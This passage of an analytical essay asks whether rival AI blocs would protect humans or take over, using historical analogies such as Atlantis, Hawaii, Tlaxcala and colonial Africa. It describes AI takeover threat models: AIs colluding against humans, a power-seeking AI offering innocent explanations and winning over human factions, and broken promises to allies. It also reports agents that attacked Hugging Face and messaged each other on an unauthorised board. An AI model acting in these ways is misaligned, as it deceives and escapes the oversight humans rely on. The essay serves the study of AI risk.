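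This leverage can disappear suddenly. If one AI bloc grows at the other's expense, humans keep their third as long as that bloc has no more than 49%. Their share falls to a fifth when the bloc reaches 50%, and to nothing at 51%, because the bloc can then win alone. Humans could also lose their leverage if the AIs split further. If there were three AI blocs with 30% each, any two could win without humans, just as any two of the three largest members could in Nassau County. Humans would also have no leverage over two equal AI blocs if winning took 60% instead of 51%, as it might in a war.

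The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which Ruthenis disputes. If each group had to decide whether to join a proposed attack, a human group's decision would affect the result only if exactly one AI bloc and the other human group joined. If every group tossed a coin, this would happen 25% of the time. If the human groups still tossed coins but the two AI blocs made the same choice 95% of the time, it would happen only 2.5% of the time, although the index would give humans the same power as before.

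### The story of Atlantis

Hanson argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that competition would keep protecting people. Employers and landlords can't exploit anyone much if others offer better terms, and every army has to worry about other armies. AIs that took over these roles would face AI competitors, and humans would have AI advisers. If an AI that ran a company or an army stopped obeying its owners, that would resemble a coup. Hanson thinks people already know how to deal with coups, and sees no reason to worry more about AI coups than human ones.

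The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in an online discussion of the post. He noted that European powers had fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world between them. He expected rival AIs to gang up on humans in a similar way, as humans had ganged up on horses. Hanson doubted that AIs would naturally form such a coalition. He replied that horses had not built humans, and that humans had not started out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

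Kokotajlo answered that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage only if they use it to make AIs loyal or to limit what AIs can do. He imagined Atlantis, an island that European explorers discover in 1500 and that nobody can invade because cliffs surround it. Europeans come as traders, craftsmen, servants and slaves, on terms that the Atlanteans choose. For religious reasons, Atlanteans may use European guns and tools but may not learn a European language or understand how the tools work. This rule represents the fact that humans can't keep up with AIs, however hard they try. By 1800 there are 100 Europeans for every Atlantean, and Europeans do nearly all the work, management and research. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control, even though the change was gradual and the Europeans began as servants.

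The story is a good argument against the idea that gradual change is safe, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question about coalitions. English, French and Spanish settlers might fight each other on Atlantis for centuries, each with Atlantean allies. The Atlanteans would still have trouble keeping control if they were 1% of the population and couldn't understand their own weapons. The story is therefore better evidence that humans could lose to divided AIs than that AIs would unite.

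Something similar happened in the Kingdom of Hawaii in the nineteenth century. Foreigners served its kings as ministers and judges, and sugar planters brought in tens of thousands of workers, mostly from China, Japan and Portugal. By 1890 Native Hawaiians were less than half the population. By then, an armed group of residents, mostly American and European, had forced the king to accept a constitution that took away much of his power. In 1893 a committee of 13 residents overthrew his successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani, while American troops stood nearby.

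Decades of work under Hawaiian law had not made these men loyal to the kingdom. But they did not act for all immigrants, since the constitution of 1887 denied Asian immigrants the vote. A foreign navy also backed them, so the coup doesn't show that they could have won alone. Native Hawaiians lost control to a small group of newcomers even though the newcomers had not all united against them.

### Whether people would notice in time

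Barnett is less worried about gradual change than Kokotajlo is. If AIs become better at coordinating only gradually, as he expects, power would also concentrate among them gradually, so people could see the trend, notice harm while it was still small, and pull back if the harm became too great. If AIs developed shared grievances, governments could reduce them by granting AIs legal rights. One reader objected that steady progress could still end with AIs acting as a single agent. Barnett thinks this would happen only after humans had handed over control, and that their smarter descendants could deal with it.

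Steady growth is a less reliable warning than Barnett suggests. In the voting example, an AI bloc that grows from 45% to 49% doesn't reduce human leverage, but reaching 51% eliminates it. To notice the growth, people also have to monitor the channels that AIs use to communicate. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages on an unauthorised board.

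People who saw the same evidence might also disagree about what it meant. Ruthenis argues that a power-seeking AI would always have an innocent explanation for its latest gain. It would stay useful to many people and make sure that shutting it down would cause obvious harm. Anyone who demanded drastic action would look hysterical until it was too late. The AI could also win over a political party, a company or a dictator, which would then defend it against other humans. Most people might see the conflict as another argument among humans rather than a fight between humanity and an AI.

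If this is right, an alliance between humans and AIs can be a stage in an AI takeover. One reader of Ruthenis's argument, thinking of colonial wars, predicted that even if robot armies marched across the land, human soldiers would march with them as allies. But the argument is weaker when several AIs are competing. A rival AI seeking human support would have good reason to expose the deception. It would also have reason to invent accusations, and humans might not be able to tell which accusations were true.

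### What Tlaxcala kept

Tlaxcala, a confederation of four small states in central Mexico, sided with a stronger newcomer and did fairly well as a result. Its main enemies were the Mexica, often called Aztecs. Ocon's *La República de Los Indios* describes a 1517 war in which the Mexica besieged the Tlaxcalans for months and cut off imports such as salt. When Hernán Cortés proposed an alliance two years later, Tlaxcala's council publicly welcomed him, then sent warriors to drive him out. If the attack failed, the council planned to blame other local groups and accept the alliance. It made peace after about two weeks of fighting. Tlaxcala gave the Spaniards food, porters and thousands of warriors, and the allies captured the Mexica capital in 1521.

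In 1535 the Spanish king pledged that Tlaxcala would keep its autonomy. According to Ocon, Tlaxcala's council adopted a Spanish form but kept its pre-conquest functions, and self-government lasted until Spain lost Mexico, three centuries after the alliance. Some noble families also prospered. Marshall, in *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, cites the Salazars, who used their Tlaxcalan ancestry to win offices, university degrees and careers in the Church.

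The Tlaxcalans had to keep defending what they had won. In 1552 their council decided to send a delegation to Charles V, the emperor and king of Spain. It had to collect money from all Tlaxcalans to pay for the journey and the lawyers, and ask the viceroy for his approval. It also ordered a painting of the conquest to remind Charles of Tlaxcala's help. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* notes that Tlaxcalans kept reminding the crown of their loyalty throughout the following centuries.

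Even this success was limited. The Tlaxcalans gave up much of their religion and owed the crown tribute, and European diseases killed most of the people of central Mexico, whichever side they had fought on. Spain also did not reliably reward its allies. Ocon points out that the Spaniards crushed some of their other native allies and gave members of the defeated Mexica prominent places in the new nobility.

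The Tlaxcalans stayed useful after the war. Marshall quotes the historian Charles Gibson, who explained that native governments cost the Spanish treasury nothing, kept order, and collected tribute. In 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families went north to settle a violent frontier for the crown in exchange for written privileges. The Tlaxcalans also learned to argue in Spanish courts and in the terms of Spanish religion. Unlike the nations in Ruthenis's story, the Spaniards and the Mexica did not find it easier to negotiate with each other than with the weaker party.

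Humans allied with AIs would lack these advantages if AIs no longer needed their work and argued about matters that humans could not follow.

### How rivals divided Africa

The partition of Africa fits Ruthenis's argument better. From November 1884 to February 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and for new claims on the African coast. No African government took part. Most colonial borders were set later, in treaties between pairs of European powers. Britain and France nearly went to war in 1898 over Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, but settled the dispute by drawing a line between their territories. By 1914, Ethiopia and Liberia were the only independent countries left in Africa.

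Colonial powers also agreed to limit what Africans could gain from rivalry between those powers. The Brussels Act of 1890 restricted sales of modern guns across most of Africa, which made it harder for Africans to buy weapons from one power to use against another. Humans might try to form this kind of cartel against rogue AIs, but in Africa it was the stronger side that formed it.

A few African rulers still exploited the rivalry. The Ethiopian emperor Menelik II acquired rifles from both France and Italy, and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. In 1895 three Tswana chiefs, from what is now Botswana, travelled to London to oppose a British government plan to hand their lands to Cecil Rhodes's company. With help from missionaries, they won the support of British churches and newspapers that had no stake in the plan. That support got them into negotiations with the government, which kept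 most of the land under its own protection instead of giving it to the company.

Ethiopia lost its protection when the European powers had something more important to negotiate, just as the tribe's offer had lost its value. Italy invaded again in October 1935. Two months later, the British and French foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Mussolini much of the country because they hoped for his help against Germany. Newspapers revealed the plan and public outrage ended it, but Italy conquered Ethiopia the next year.

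The colonial powers still fought each other after partitioning Africa. British and German forces fought in East Africa during the First World War, and both relied on African porters. Roughly 100,000 of the porters who served the British died, mostly of disease and hunger, even though Britain's coalition won. A war between AI blocs could likewise kill many humans on the winning side.

It is hard to know how much better communication contributed to the partition. European governments had embassies in each other's capitals, telegraph lines and a common diplomatic tradition. They also had machine guns, and might have conquered most of Africa even if African rulers had attended every meeting. The rulers' absence may have been partly a result of their military weakness. But the partition shows that rivals don't have to become friends to take what weaker people own. Egypt's mamluks likewise fought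 one another for the throne while keeping Egyptians from it.

### What protects people who have little to offer

Africans still had labour that colonial governments wanted, but humans may eventually not have even that. Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans." He said that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of one to three models, about ten minds could decide almost everything. Those minds might belong to opposing coalitions, but the humans in each would still depend on what their own AIs wanted.

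In his exchange with Hanson, Kokotajlo granted that all but one of the AIs might join humans to defeat the remaining one. The winners would then have to choose their next target, and humans would become more tempting as their share of power shrank. Humans could also weaken their own coalition, because an AI that didn't worry about civilian deaths would have more freedom in a war. He expected each group of AIs to win human support early on with promises it didn't intend to keep.

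Barnett thinks humans' weakness could also protect them. An AI that could easily defeat humans would have little to fear from them, and so little reason to accept the losses of a war. Suppose an AI bloc with 50 units of resources uses 1 unit to keep its human allies alive and safe. Abandoning them would save 2% of its resources, but other AIs might conclude that it betrays its partners. If the bloc later grew to 5,000 units, its human allies might be less useful to it, but if protecting them still took 1 unit, that would be only 0.02% of its resources.

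Protecting humans might not always take so few resources. Humans need clean air, fresh water and farmland, while machines can work in places where humans would die, so protecting humans could mean leaving much of the Earth's surface unused. In the discussion of Ruthenis's argument about innocent explanations, one reader compared future humans to the Sentinelese, an isolated people in the Bay of Bengal whom outsiders could easily kill but have no need to. Another reader answered that machines might gradually use up the things humans need to live without intending to kill them. Even if AIs left humans alone, humans would have no more say in the world's future than the Sentinelese have in India's.

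Hanson hopes that AIs would respect human property to keep their own safe, but humans and AIs are so easy to tell apart that AIs could agree to protect only each other's property. European powers did much the same when they respected each other's colonies while ignoring the claims of the people who lived there. An AI might also respect a human's property because it needed that person's data center or legal title, but only until it could get these elsewhere.

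Humans could ask for guarantees while their help was still valuable. But they would help early and receive most of their reward later, when they might no longer be able to punish a broken promise. An AI that hoped for more human help would have a reason to keep its word, but that reason would weaken as it needed humans less. Humans might do better to keep something they could withhold, such as control over power stations, than to accept a promise of future wealth. But a bloc trying to win a war would be under pressure to take control of anything so important.

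The most reliable protection would be AIs that cared about their human allies for the humans' own sake. One participant in the same discussion asked why people would let AIs accumulate wealth when they could train competitors that kept nothing for themselves. The reply was that people probably couldn't make perfectly loyal AIs, and would settle for slightly power-seeking ones because they would bring great benefits. AIs would gradually become more independent, and once they had legal rights, humans could no longer simply replace them.

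The first participant thought humans were more likely to suffer one limited loss than a steady decline, because mostly loyal AIs could help make their successors more loyal. If each generation of AIs instead kept 99% of the previous generation's concern for humans, 37% would be left after 100 generations. Competition between coalitions could make the decline worse, since a coalition might not wait to check its new models if its rival was about to deploy better ones.
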